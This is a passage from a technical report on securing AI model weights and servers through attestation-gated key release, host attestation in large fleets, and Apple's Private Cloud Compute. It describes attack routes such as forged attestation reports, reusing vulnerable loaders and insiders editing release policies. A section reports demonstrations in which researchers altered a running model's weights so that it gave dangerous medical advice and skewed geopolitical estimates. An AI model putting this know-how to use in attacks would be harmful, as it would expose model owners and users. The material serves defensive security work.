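A host that submitted the evidence itself would receive A and B but could open neither. Opening A requires the private key, which stays inside the virtual machine, and opening B requires the contents of A. If the host substituted its own public key, the hash would no longer match the signed report. If it reused an old report, the nonce would be wrong.

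The hash also covers the GPU's evidence, so nobody can swap in another GPU's report on the way to the broker. As with Intel's composite token, the verifier still relies on the measured software to request evidence from the right GPU. Wrapping also doesn't protect against an attacker who can forge the processor's report, because the attacker can put any public key in it.

### One policy and three machines

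Trustee uses two policies to decide whether to release a key. The attestation policy compares the evidence with reference values and grades the machine. The resource policy specifies which grades are sufficient for each key. An owner can therefore set stricter conditions for its best model than for an older one.

The grades follow the draft standard by Voit and colleagues. A grade from 2 to 31 means that something is judged trustworthy, one from 32 to 95 is a warning, and one of 96 or higher counts against the machine. An example policy in Red Hat's *Trustee 값, 정책 및 시크릿 구성*, a Korean edition of its configuration guide, starts every machine at 33 for software, 97 for hardware and 36 for configuration. Its simplest rules, written for test evidence, improve the software grade to 3 if the launch measurement is on the approved list, and the hardware grade to 2 if the firmware's security version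 is on it. If nobody has supplied a reference value, the starting grade stays in place.

The table applies these rules to three imaginary machines, each with an approved configuration and a GPU that passes. The resource policy is the strict one Red Hat describes, which releases a key only if the verifier affirms both the processor and the GPU.

| Machine | Software | Hardware | Configuration | Decision | Reason |
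|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully matching | 3 | 2 | 2 | Release the key | All the grades affirm trust |
| Outdated firmware | 3 | 97 | 2 | Refuse | The firmware version is not on the approved list |
| Unknown software | 33 | 2 | 2 | Refuse | The launch measurement is not on the approved list |

The machine with outdated firmware gets 97, the worst grade in the table, although it may need only a routine update. In the draft standard, 97 means that the verifier does not recognise the hardware or firmware. Genuine hardware with known flaws has a milder code, 32, but a rule that only checks whether a version is on a list cannot distinguish the two cases.

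An owner who wants to give operators a month to install the update could add the old version to the list, but then the outdated machine would get the same grades as the fully matching one. A better option is to write a rule that grades the old version 32 and have the resource policy accept 32 for less valuable models until a fixed date. The machine with unknown software needs an investigation to determine whether someone tampered with it or installed an unregistered update.

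A machine can get a full pass even when the verifier reaches no conclusion in some of the standard's eight categories. In Red Hat's sample token from a passing machine, the processor has a grade of 0, which means no conclusion, in five categories, including the file system.

The choice of resource policy matters even more. According to Confidential Containers' *Attestation with Trustee*, the default policy accepts any evidence that does not come from the project's test generator, so all three machines in the table would receive the key. The documentation states that the default makes no guarantees about the software, and it recommends releasing secrets only to machines that the verifier affirms. An owner who installs the broker with this default keeps the weights from ordinary servers, but not from a TEE running software written to steal them.

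A quick test could miss the lenient default. In the exercise in NVIDIA's *Attestation*, a client requests a key using fake evidence and gets the reply "Access denied by policy". This confirms that the broker is running, but the lenient default produces the same reply. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* has more demanding tests, in which the broker or the platform must refuse an altered virtual machine image, a GPU outside confidential mode and expired verification data.

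### Which program gets the key

Launch measurements don't cover programs loaded after launch, which can include the one that handles the weights. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes this problem in the company's own version of Kubernetes, which runs all of a server's pods inside one confidential virtual machine. Two pods running different programs had the same attestation, so either could have fetched the other's key. The company then gave each workload a separate identity, so a pod that runs a different container image, or the right image with different start-up options, now gets the encrypted weights but not the key.

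Confidential Containers avoids the sharing problem by giving each pod its own virtual machine, but it still has to identify the container. It does this with a settings document called init-data. The host supplies the document at start-up, and the hardware evidence includes a hash of it. The document can include a policy that limits what the host may ask the virtual machine to do, including which containers it may start. The owner's resource policy can check the hash before releasing the key. Without this check, a customer might be able to load its own container into an approved virtual machine and have it request the weights.

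The administrator of a Kubernetes cluster is another risk. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) warn in *ENCLAVEX* that an administrator can use a standard command to open a session inside a running confidential virtual machine and take full control of it. Encrypting memory against the host does not help, because the session runs inside the virtual machine.

Their design sends the key to one attested application instead of the whole virtual machine. A module in the virtual machine's kernel measures the running application and signs the result, and a separate service checks it before sending the key. The kernel also blocks memory dumps, which would otherwise let the administrator copy the key out of the application's memory. On a server with an H200, these additions caused no measurable slowdown compared with an ordinary confidential virtual machine. Confidential mode itself had a throughput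 overhead of 35% to 63% in the same tests, which used a small model. To address the risk from the administrator, NVIDIA's tests instead require the platform to block the administrator's command altogether.

Even the right program can leak weights through a bug. NVIDIA's design does not guarantee protection against flaws in the application. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that a model owner needs defences against customers who try to reconstruct the model from the deployed service. They recommend a small, general-purpose loader that decrypts a model, runs it and does nothing else with the weights. The loader must not contain the owner's secrets, because anyone who has the program can reverse-engineer it.

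### Leases, rotation and outages

Once a machine has the key, the owner cannot take it back. Deleting the broker's copy stops later requests but does not affect a key already in a machine's memory. The expiry time in the Confidential Containers protocol applies to the session with the broker, so a delivered key remains usable after the session ends.

One way to limit this is a short lease, under which the approved software erases the key and the decrypted weights at a deadline unless the machine has passed attestation again. The owner can rely on the erasure only because attestation has identified the software, and only if the host cannot slow or set back the clock the software uses. Repeating attestation catches a newly revoked certificate or a measurement the owner no longer approves, but not an intruder in the running software.

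The length of the lease determines how quickly the owner can withdraw the model and how long the service can run during a broker outage. Suppose that each lease lasts six hours and that machines renew when two hours remain. If the owner withdraws approval, every machine stops within six hours. If the broker breaks down, each machine has between two and six hours left, depending on when it last renewed. If renewals are spread evenly, half the machines stop within four hours and all of them within six. A one-hour lease would let the owner withdraw the model within an hour, but a one-hour broker outage would stop every machine.

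Without leases, machines that already hold the key keep working through an outage, but any that restart stop working, and the operator cannot add new ones. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* lists events to prepare for, including failures of the broker and its key store, expired verification data, and an emergency shutdown of key release. An outage at NVIDIA's attestation service also blocks new machines under Red Hat's default settings or when Intel's composite token is used. Backup brokers and local copies of verification data reduce the risk, but a backup broker that skipped the check could release the key to unverified machines.

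Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that owners of especially risky models keep the key service offline and connect it only when a machine needs to decrypt the weights. An attacker would then have fewer chances to request a key, and an unexpected request would be easier to notice in the logs. However, a server that crashes overnight may have to wait for somebody to connect the service.

Owners can also rotate, or replace, keys. In many systems, a data key encrypts the weights, and a second key, held in the key service, encrypts the data key. Replacing the second key is quick because the owner has to re-encrypt only the data key. If a machine has leaked the data key, the owner has to re-encrypt the weights and replace every stored copy, each about a terabyte for a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each.

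Key rotation does not protect copies that a thief already has. Someone who kept the old ciphertext and the old data key can still read that version of the model. A thief with only the ciphertext can store it and wait for the key to leak or for somebody to break the encryption. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore advise against protecting too many copies with one key and against treating the theft of encrypted weights as harmless.

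When a new version of approved software comes into use, the owner also has to remove the old version's measurement from the policy. Otherwise, if an old loader has a serious bug, an attacker can start it, pass attestation, receive the key and then exploit the bug. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack ("enclave" is another word for a TEE).

### Who controls the policy

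In Trustee, an administrator's private key authorises changes to both policies, to the reference values and to the stored secrets. Whoever holds that key can approve a measurement of their own software and then collect the weights without attacking any hardware. More generally, Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that a person who can edit a key service's decryption policy can, in practice, decrypt the model.

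A separate tool can also send reference values directly to Trustee's store, without the administrator's key. These messages are generally supposed to be signed, but by default the store also accepts an unsigned format meant for testing. Before using Trustee for real weights, an operator should turn that format off and restrict network access to the store.

NVIDIA's documents don't fully specify who should have these powers. The *Conclusion* to NVIDIA's reference architecture gives the model provider control of the encrypted model and its keys. *Appendix F. Deployment Detail Checklist* assigns the broker, its policy and the reference values to the supplier of the confidential computing software and a "key-release authority". The model provider could be that authority, but the contract has to specify this. If the supplier can approve new measurements on its own, the owner is trusting the supplier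 with the weights.

Before anyone approves a new measurement, Pattern Labs and Anthropic want the model owner and the service provider to be able to read the loader's source code, and each to build it independently and compare the results byte for byte. Otherwise, whichever party built the loader could have added a way to copy the weights or the customer's data. There is less to approve for the GPU. Red Hat's default policy has no GPU reference values of its own and accepts NVIDIA's judgement.

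Where the key service runs also affects who has control. Running it in the cloud that hosts the model is the most convenient option, but an intruder who takes over the owner's cloud account can change the policy and decrypt the weights. An owner who runs the service on its own machine avoids this risk, but has to build it securely, check attestation reports correctly and protect a connection over an outside network. The third option is to run the key service inside the same TEE as the model, so the key never leaves protected memory. This is hard to build if the TEE has no permanent storage, because the key is lost when the machine restarts.

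The largest cloud providers all offer key services that can require attestation before releasing a key. Amazon's key service reads the signed report from a Nitro Enclave, Amazon's type of TEE, compares the measurements with the customer's policy and can return a key encrypted with a public key from the report. Google and Microsoft each use a separate attestation service, which checks the evidence and issues a token that the key service examines. With Google's Confidential Space, the customer's policy can name an approved container image, while Microsoft's Azure Key Vault attaches the release policy to the key itself. These services save the owner a lot of engineering, but the company that hosts the model also runs the key service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic object that such a provider could bypass the policy and decrypt the weights, which defeats the purpose for an owner who does not trust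 the provider.

For the most dangerous models, the owner's staff may be part of the threat. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a RAND report that defines five levels of security for model weights. They read the top two, which are meant to withstand state-backed thieves, as effectively requiring the key service to be inside the TEE. Unencrypted weights would still exist wherever the owner trained the model, and in any backups. The owner could destroy those copies after encrypting the model, or train inside a TEE so that no employee ever has direct access to the weights.

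### The Weight Custody Manifest

Each of these systems has its own format for the conditions for releasing a key. In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE released a proposed open standard for these conditions, the Weight Custody Manifest. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes it as a developer preview with a specification, a software kit and a public test suite. The standard is meant for model builders whose customers insist on running the model on infrastructure the customers control.

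The builder signs a set of conditions, and the weights stay encrypted until the customer's machine proves that it meets them. The exchange is similar to the one in Confidential Containers, where the workload requests a single-use challenge from a broker and replies with attestation evidence that binds together the challenge, a measurement of the workload and a key for protecting the broker's reply. The broker checks the certificates, signatures, revocation status and freshness, then returns the decryption key in encrypted form. The builder can withdraw access later if the conditions change, but this doesn't erase weights that somebody has already copied out.

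The public demonstration runs the broker and the workload in a single ordinary program, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key, and uses none of the hardware that the standard is supposed to check. The test suite's 91 checks also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs. Passing them shows that an implementation follows the protocol's logic, but a builder needs a separate test on the actual servers to find out whether the hardware check works there.

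OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers hosted by Microsoft and Google. It also says two independent builds of the software kit produced identical output across 5,948 files, which would help customers calculate reference values themselves. These results are more relevant than the demonstration, but the public cannot reproduce the hardware runs from the quick-start version.

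The standard also depends on the signing keys in the chips staying secret. An attacker who has extracted a key from the hardware can forge reports that the broker will accept as genuine, and the broker will then release the weights. OPAQUE refers users to the published research on physical attacks and does not claim to have solved the problem.

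## Keeping unverified servers out of a provider's fleet

A key broker lets a model owner refuse someone else's machine. Cloud providers also check their own physical servers, which is called host attestation, and give no credentials or work to servers that fail. Providers want to catch servers that were tampered with in transit from the factory, still run firmware with known flaws, or came back from repair with the wrong software.

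These events are routine in a large fleet. Microsoft says its Azure cloud has millions of servers. Every day it adds thousands and reboots, reinstalls or repairs thousands more.

In host attestation, the provider is both the verifier and the relying party. Customers normally see neither the evidence nor the policy. The check therefore protects them against outsiders and faults in the provider's supply chain, but not against the provider itself.

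### Trusted compute pools

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a series of prototypes for other organisations to copy. Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues (2021), in *Hardware-Enabled Security*, describe a trusted compute pool, a group of servers that have passed attestation and that the operator reserves for sensitive work. It works in five steps:

1. A server performs a measured boot of its firmware and operating system.
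2. An attestation service checks the signed measurements.
3. The service reports the result to a management server.
4. The scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to servers, places any job that requires a trusted server only on one that passed.
5. The management server repeats the check at intervals.

The operator can also give each server an asset tag, a label such as its country or the type of customer it serves. The security hardware stores the tag, and the server adds it to the measurements at each boot. If a hospital's job requires a trusted server in Germany, the scheduler will skip trusted servers tagged "France" and any server tagged "Germany" that failed its last check.

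The signature confirms only which location tag the operator assigned. If the operator moves the server to another country without changing the tag, the hardware will keep signing the old location. The reference values have a similar weakness. The prototype records them from servers in "pristine condition", so if a server was already compromised at that point, its compromised state becomes the approved one.

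Bartock and colleagues suggest measuring servers as often as every five minutes. These checks can detect a server that has rebooted into different software, but no check of boot measurements can detect an intruder in the running system. NIST says the prototype should reveal unauthorised changes sooner but will not stop attacks from succeeding.

*Hardware-Enabled Security*, NIST's 2022 sequel about enforcing such policies, describes a prototype in which the operator chooses between two modes. In "inform" mode, the system only logs a server's loss of trusted status. In "enforce" mode, it drains the server, moving its work elsewhere, and removes it from the cluster. The prototype's cluster had only one physical worker server, and its other workers were virtual machines. It therefore demonstrates the mechanism but provides little evidence of how it would work across a large fleet. The newest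 report in the *Hardware-Enabled Security* series, a May 2026 draft by Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, covers confidential virtual machines and key release for AI models.

### Google's sealed credentials and scheduler checks

Google's published accounts, from May 2024, describe two separate controls. The first applies when a machine boots. Every production machine has a credential, made up of a private key and a certificate, that other machines check before they exchange traffic with it. Google seals this credential, which means encrypting it so that the machine's Titan security chip will decrypt it only if the machine has booted the intended software. A machine that boots anything else cannot use its credential, so it cannot join its cluster or receive jobs. Nobody has to examine a report, because a machine that can use its credential must have booted correctly.

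Sealing also helps Google retire vulnerable software. If researchers find a flaw in one version of the kernel, Google distributes a fixed version and issues each machine a new credential sealed to that version. It also revokes the old credentials so that machines can't keep using them with the flawed kernel.

Titan's firmware can have flaws too, so the chip ties its keys to version numbers. Firmware version 7, for example, can obtain the keys for versions up to 7 but not the key for version 8. After releasing version 8, Google can seal new credentials to that version's key. An attacker who reinstalls version 7 cannot open them, but an updated chip can still open credentials sealed to earlier versions.

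The second control applies just before a machine receives work. Google's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* explains that one server may contain several roots of trust, such as one for the main processor and another for a network card. Google writes a signed policy for each machine, listing the unique hardware identity of every root of trust and the firmware version and measurements it should report. The scheduler sends the machine a nonce, collects the signed measurements and compares them with the policy. If they match, the machine receives the job and short-lived credentials, which the job needs to make any meaningful use of network services.

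Listing each component individually makes substitution harder. A valid report from a network card of the same model in another server would fail, because that card has a different identity. The composite tokens that customers use to check a processor and a GPU together lack such an inventory. Google's examples do not include AI accelerators, although it designed the system to accommodate new kinds of components.

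A scheduler that waited for an outside service at every check would stop whenever that service went down. According to Koch's *Platform Integrity Attestation at Scale*, high availability is one of the main constraints on attestation in Google's fleet. Google therefore stores each signed policy on the machine it describes, and gives every verifier a local copy of the necessary public keys and the revocation list. A verifier may accept a revoked policy until the updated list arrives, but Google can send urgent updates during an incident.

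When a machine fails attestation, Google stops giving it customer jobs until it passes. Google also alerts its repair system, which tries to reinstall the machine's software automatically.

### Host attestation in Azure

Microsoft runs an attestation service in a locked-down part of each Azure cluster. Microsoft's *Measured boot and host attestation* explains that each server submits its TPM boot log, which the service compares with a policy. The service checks, among other things, that debugging is off and that Secure Boot is on. Secure Boot blocks start-up software without an approved signature, and Microsoft's servers arrive from the factory with it enabled.

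The service also checks the lists of approved and revoked signatures. An attacker who could add a signing key to the approved list could run malicious software with Secure Boot still on. Another measurement covers the rules on which drivers and other privileged programs may load after boot. The server enforces those rules while it runs, so a boot measurement can have some effect on software that loads later. A violation alerts Microsoft's security staff.

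A server that passes attestation receives credentials that only it can unseal, and uses them to obtain further permissions. If a server fails, Azure blocks all communication to and from it and opens an incident. Staff look for the cause and for signs of an intrusion before they repair the server and let it try to rejoin the fleet.

| | NIST prototypes | Google | Microsoft Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
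| Measurements cover | Firmware, operating system, asset tag | Firmware and boot software for each root of trust | Boot software, Secure Boot lists, debug settings, driver rules |
| Time of check | At boot, then at intervals | At boot and before work arrives | Before the server joins or rejoins the fleet |
| Depends on passing | Jobs that require a trusted server | Machine credential, jobs, task credentials | Credentials and all communication with the fleet |
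| Response to failure | Log and alert, or drain and remove | No jobs, automatic reinstallation | Network block, investigation, then repair |

Google reports that most attestation failures come from bugs in software rollouts, so it repairs a failed server before investigating. This restores capacity quickly, but reinstalling the software can erase traces of an intruder. Microsoft investigates first, which preserves the traces but requires people to examine them. Neither company's account gives the number of servers that fail or how long they stay out of service, so an outsider cannot tell which approach works better.

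### From failure to readmission

Taken together, these systems suggest a sequence for dealing with a server that fails:

1. Stop new placements. This costs only capacity, so the scheduler can do it automatically after any failure.
2. Revoke the server's credentials. Short-lived ones soon expire by themselves, but other machines have to learn that the longer-lived ones are no longer valid.
3. Restrict the network, leaving only the connections that investigators and repair systems need.
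4. Drain the running work or terminate it.
5. Preserve evidence. Investigators need the boot log and a copy of the firmware, and the contents of memory disappear if anyone restarts the server first.
6. Repair the server by reinstalling software, updating firmware or replacing parts.
7. Attest it again after a fresh boot.
8. Readmit it with new credentials, because an intruder may have copied the old ones.

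Steps 2 to 4 can conflict, because a job needs credentials and a network connection to move its data elsewhere. If the failure follows a routine update and looks harmless, the operator can drain the server before cutting it off. If an intrusion seems likely, cutting the server off immediately is safer, even though the job is lost. Draining would give the intruder more time and could carry altered data to the next server. Azure can block a server completely because it performs the check before the server handles customers' work, so there are usually no jobs to drain.

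Reinstalling a server's operating system does not remove malicious firmware, and attesting the server again will reveal such firmware only if something measures it. NIST's first prototype relies for repairs on a baseboard management controller, a small computer inside the server that lets administrators control the server remotely, even when it is off. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports 18 vulnerabilities in one set of controller firmware, and warns that a compromised controller can give an attacker lasting, hidden access to a whole fleet. In June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a controller flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited, the first such flaw on the list according to Cybersecurity News (2026).

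Google limits the damage a compromised controller could do by using it only to carry messages during attestation. Each root of trust signs its own measurements, so the controller could block a report but not forge one. In one Microsoft server design, the controller has its own root of trust, which authenticates and measures the controller's firmware.

### One failed server in a training run

Most cloud jobs can move to another server, and a chatbot service with 1,000 servers can keep running if it loses one. Losing a server is more disruptive to a large training run, because the servers typically exchange results at every step and the others have to wait if one disappears. The operator then has to add a replacement and restart from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and the state of its training.

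Suppose a run uses 1,000 servers, saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes and takes 10 minutes to restart. Removing a server at a random moment wastes an average of 15 minutes of training plus the restart:

25 minutes × 1,000 servers ≈ 417 server-hours

If five servers fail attestation and the operator removes them one at a time, the run loses about 2,083 server-hours. If the operator removes all five just after the next checkpoint, the run loses only the 10-minute restart, or 167 server-hours. But waiting for the checkpoint leaves the suspect servers connected to the model for up to half an hour longer.

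A real compromise could waste far more work, because every server contributes to the shared model. If a server passes attestation on Monday, then restarts unexpectedly on Thursday and fails, the measurements show that something changed but not when. If the operator cannot rule out tampering with the training itself, the last checkpoint it can trust is Monday's, and going back to it would discard three days of training, or 72,000 server-hours.

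More frequent checks would not necessarily shorten that period, because servers in a long run may go weeks without the restart that would update their measurements. Most failures during a run will therefore involve a server that has just rebooted or a policy that has just changed. The operator can avoid failures caused by policy changes by approving software for the whole run, unless a serious flaw is found. It can also attest spare servers in advance, so that replacing a failed server takes minutes.

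### Fifty false failures

Firmware updates change measurements across a whole fleet. According to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026), updates were still rolling out in December 2026 for an 18-year-old flaw in UEFI, the firmware that starts most modern servers. Attackers can use it to bypass Secure Boot, so providers have a strong reason to install the fix quickly.

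A provider with 10,000 servers, each with eight GPUs, might install an update on all of them at once and find that 0.5% fail attestation although nothing is wrong with them. Perhaps they have an unusual network card that changes one measurement, and nobody added the new value to the policy. The provider loses the use of 50 servers, or 400 GPUs. If engineers take a day to correct the policy, the loss is 1,200 server-hours. Automatic reinstallation does not help, because the servers will fail again for the same reason.

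Most providers could manage without 0.5% of their capacity for a day, but investigating the failures would be harder. At four hours per server, checking all 50 would take 200 hours of staff time. The false failures can also hide a real one. If one other server is compromised, 51 servers fail, and each has only about a 2% chance of being the compromised one. After clearing the first 30, staff will be tempted to clear the rest without checking them.

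Providers limit such errors by updating a few servers first. The table shows what the provider could expect at each stage if every server independently had a 0.5% chance of failing.

| Servers updated so far | Expected false failures | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 50 | Practically zero |

A trial on 100 servers would immediately reveal a mistake that affected every machine, but it would probably miss this one. It would almost certainly show up by the time the provider had updated 1,000 servers. Google automatically stops a rollout when attestation failures rise. If the imaginary provider did the same at that point, it would lose about five servers instead of 50. In practice, failures with a common cause are not independent, so the trial should include every hardware configuration in the fleet instead of 100 machines chosen at random.

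If each server independently has a 0.5% chance of failing attestation, a training run that needs 1,000 particular servers has only a 0.7% chance that all of them will pass. Ten spares raise the chance of having enough servers to above 98%. But if failures come from an unusual network card used throughout the cluster, spares from the same cluster will fail too.

Staging has a security cost because the remaining servers keep the old flaw. If the provider updates 100 servers immediately, 900 after two days and 9,000 after a week, the delay adds 64,800 server-days of exposure:

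(900 × 2) + (9,000 × 7) = 64,800

During that week, the provider has to accept both firmware versions. If it uses one approved list for the whole fleet, an attacker can put the old firmware back on an updated server, and the server will still pass attestation. Google avoids this by using separate policies. Once a machine is due for the new version, its policy can require only that version, and Google revokes the previous policy.

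### What exceptions let in

If the provider wants to use some of the 50 servers before it finishes investigating, it should first compare their measurements. If all 50 report the same unexpected value, and engineers can reproduce it from approved firmware and the unusual card, they can add that value to the policy for servers with that card. This corrects the reference values and requires no exception. The compromised server will probably report a different value and stay out of the fleet.

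If engineers cannot yet explain the value, the provider can give the servers less sensitive work. They might run public models on test data for up to three days, on a separate network. This recovers some capacity without exposing customers' data or valuable weights. Without the separate network, an intruder could use one of these servers to attack its neighbours.

The most dangerous choice is to ignore all firmware failures until the problem is fixed. The compromised server would then have full access along with the 50 healthy ones. An attacker who learned of the exception could also tamper with firmware on other servers, since those failures would be ignored too. NIST's "inform" mode creates the same risk if an operator turns it on for a trial and never switches to "enforce". A safer exception covers only specific servers and one exact measurement, and expires automatically.

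Operators of AI servers face extra pressure to make exceptions because GPU drivers load into the kernel, where Secure Boot restricts what may run. Google Cloud acknowledges limitations of Secure Boot on customers' GPU machines and offers a simpler way to set it up. An operator who turns Secure Boot off to get one driver working also loses its protection against everything else it would have blocked.

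### Tampering below the model

In October 2026 the security company Eclypsium published a study of what an attacker could do to an AI model by compromising the machine it runs on. Eclypsium sells firmware security products, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. NVIDIA was its partner in the demonstration, according to *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026).

*AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) describes two demonstrations in which researchers remotely altered a model's weights. In one, the model raised its estimate of the probability that China would invade Taiwan. In the other, it advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate care. Eclypsium says such an attack can take less than a minute and that users would not notice it. It says hardware from other companies is also at risk. Two independent hardware security experts endorsed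 the findings. NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong protection against unauthorised memory access prevents the attack.

Subtler changes may be more useful to an attacker. In *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, Geller (2026) reports the study's warning that an attacker could steer a coding model towards insecure code. Geller identifies the host machine, with its operating system and graphics drivers, as the easiest target. Firmware, memory controllers, management processors and attached devices also control a running model, so an attacker could target any of them.

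Whether host attestation would detect such an attack depends on what the attacker changes. If the attacker installs altered firmware or a different kernel, the next measured boot will record the change. A Google machine would then be unable to use its credential, and Azure would block the server. A compromised management controller or network card will cause attestation to fail only if it has its own root of trust and the policy covers it. Attestation will miss altered weights on disk unless the measured software checks them when loading them.

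Host attestation is weakest against an attacker who breaks into a running system and changes the weights in memory. The demonstrations altered weights in running systems, so a boot check could at most have detected earlier tampering that gave the attacker access.

Confidential computing offers more protection against an attacker on the host, which is consistent with NVIDIA's reply, but not against one who breaks into the virtual machine. A provider's software could also hash the weights in memory at intervals. An hourly check would miss an attacker who changed the weights for ten minutes between checks and restored them, and an intruder who controlled the kernel could falsify the result.

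## Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) has the customer's device check the servers, whereas host attestation leaves customers relying on the provider's own check. An iPhone, iPad or Mac encrypts each request so that only servers that have proved they run publicly listed software can read it. The device is therefore both verifier and relying party, and it withholds the user's data from servers that fail the check.

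Apple announced PCC in June 2024 as the cloud part of Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features. Small models on the device handle simpler tasks, and PCC runs the larger models. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan et al., 2026) examined the software on Apple's devices and found that a Mac proofread and rewrote text by itself but used PCC to summarise an email or turn notes into a table. The device has no setting for using only the local models. It decides when to use PCC without telling the user, so many people who depend on PCC's checks have probably never heard of it.

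Apple decrypts requests on its servers and tries to limit what anyone can do with them there. Homomorphic encryption would let the servers compute on the data without decrypting it, but it is far too slow. *OpenPcc* (2026), which proposes an open alternative to Apple's system, cites one homomorphic design that generates about 0.2 tokens per second.

### Five requirements

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the first public description of the design, sets out five requirements.

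The first requirement is stateless computation. A server may use personal data only to answer the request and must keep none of it afterwards, even in logs. The software deletes the data once it has replied. In case any remains, the Secure Enclave, the security processor in Apple's chips, creates new random encryption keys for the server's data volume at every restart and does not save the old ones, which makes anything left on the volume unreadable.

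Apple also wants its guarantees to be enforceable by technical controls, without relying on components outside the protected servers. In an ordinary cloud, a load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers, may decrypt thousands of requests and log them while an engineer investigates a fault. Apple's load balancers do not have the keys to decrypt requests. Each protected server runs only code that Apple has signed and approved for that server, and nobody can add code after start-up.

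The third requirement, no privileged runtime access, means that Apple's staff must have no way to bypass the protections, even during an outage. The servers have no remote shell, debugging tools or general-purpose logging. Only logs and metrics in predefined formats can leave the servers. Trail of Bits' *PCC*, a review by a security company, points out that these restrictions reduce Apple's ability to monitor its service, which could make it less reliable.

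Apple requires that an attacker who compromises a few servers be unable to steer a chosen person's requests to them, a property it calls non-targetability. To meet this requirement, Apple hides who sent each request and lets only a small group of servers decrypt it.

The last requirement is verifiable transparency. Outside researchers must be able to inspect the software and confirm that the live servers run the same software.

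### One request from device to server

Dittmar and colleagues traced how a device obtains permission to use PCC. Combined with Apple's description of the attestation check, a request goes like this:

1. The device identifies itself to Apple's Identity Service and receives a long-lived pass, called a token granting token.
2. It uses this pass to collect a batch of one-time tokens. The exchange goes through a relay that another company runs, which hides the device's internet address from Apple.
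3. When a task needs PCC, the device asks for servers. The load balancer does not know who is asking, and returns a small group that are likely to be free.
4. The device examines each server's attestation bundle, which ties the server's public key to a certificate and signed measurements. It checks that the certificate is valid and that the measurements match a release in Apple's transparency log, a public, append-only record of approved software.
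5. The device encrypts the request with a payload key and wraps that key for each server that passed.
6. It sends the result through the relay with a one-time token. Apple's gateway checks the token and forwards the request to a server.
7. The server unwraps the payload key, decrypts the request, runs the model and returns the answer.
8. The server deletes the request and the answer.

A server running unlisted software fails at step 4, so the device does not wrap the payload key for it. If somebody forwarded the request to that server anyway, the server could not decrypt it. The device acts as the key broker here, applying the same rule to a single request.

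The tokens rely on blind signatures, which let Apple sign a token without seeing it. A toy version uses a public exponent of 3, a private exponent of 7, and remainders after division by 33. Suppose the device's token is the number 5. The device picks a secret number, 2, and disguises the token:

5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves 7

Apple signs the 7 with its private exponent:

7⁷ = 823,543, which leaves 28

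The device divides 28 by its secret number and gets 14, a valid signature on the original token. Anyone can check it with the public exponent, because 14³ is 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33. Apple saw only 7 and 28 when it signed, so it cannot tell which device the 5 and 14 came from when somebody later presents them. Real tokens use numbers hundreds of digits long.

Wrapping each request's key for only a small group of servers limits the damage a compromised server can do. Suppose PCC had 10,000 servers, and each device wrapped its key for 40 of them, chosen at random. An attacker who controlled one server could decrypt one request in 250, but couldn't choose whose. The attacker would need about 170 servers and a copy of the ciphertext to have an even chance of decrypting a particular request.

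An attacker who also controlled the load balancer could make it offer the attacker's servers more often. Apple says auditors can detect this from statistics on which servers the load balancer picks. Trail of Bits doubts this, since an attacker with that much control could probably fake the statistics unless the auditors watched the network itself.

Dittmar and colleagues found that the live service checked tokens less strictly than Apple's documentation describes. The gateway accepted the same "one-time" token between two and five times. The servers did not check the signature on the token granting token or whether the one-time token came from that token granting token. These gaps mostly weaken Apple's defences against people who overuse the service.

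The team also found that a device's requests can be linked to one another. Each one-time token comes with a value that ties it to the device's token granting token, so anyone who has both tokens and the value can work out which requests came from the same device. Apple reduces the risk by giving all three only to the server that processes the request, but a compromised server could still group the requests it received. In response to the team's reports, Apple clarified its documentation but did not change the checks.

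### What outsiders can inspect

The log contains measurements of all the code that runs on PCC. Apple cannot remove a release from it undetected, because a researcher who kept an earlier copy can check that the new log extends the old one. Users can also see on their own devices which software handled their requests. A log operator might show some users a different list, and people would have to compare copies to notice the difference.

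Apple publishes the software image behind each entry. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, from October 2024, adds three resources. One is source code for some of the security-critical parts, including the program that builds and checks attestations, the program on the device that enforces the log check, and the filter on outgoing logs. Trail of Bits had wanted to know what the outgoing logs could contain, and the filter's code provides a partial answer.

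Apple provides a Virtual Research Environment, which runs the Private Cloud Compute server software in a virtual machine on an ordinary Mac. Researchers can check the consistency of the log of software releases, download and start any release, send requests to demonstration models, and modify the software to see how it behaves. Apple also pays for reports of flaws, up to $1 million for the most serious remote attack and up to $100,000 for a way to run unattested code from a privileged position on the network.

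Outsiders have used this access. In 2026 Apple paid Drinor Selmanaj, founder of the security company Sentry, $150,000 for finding a flaw. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) traces it to unsafe handling of file paths. According to Amir's *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability* (2026), the flaw allowed an attacker to write files with full administrator rights and redirect data about the AI service's operation. A server with this flaw would have passed the log check, because the flaw was in Apple's own software.

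Apple's research environment is a simulation, and researchers cannot load their own programs onto the production servers. Apple gives itself up to 90 days after logging a release to publish the software image, although it promises to publish sooner if the related software updates come out first. A phone may therefore send data to software that no outsider has yet been able to inspect.

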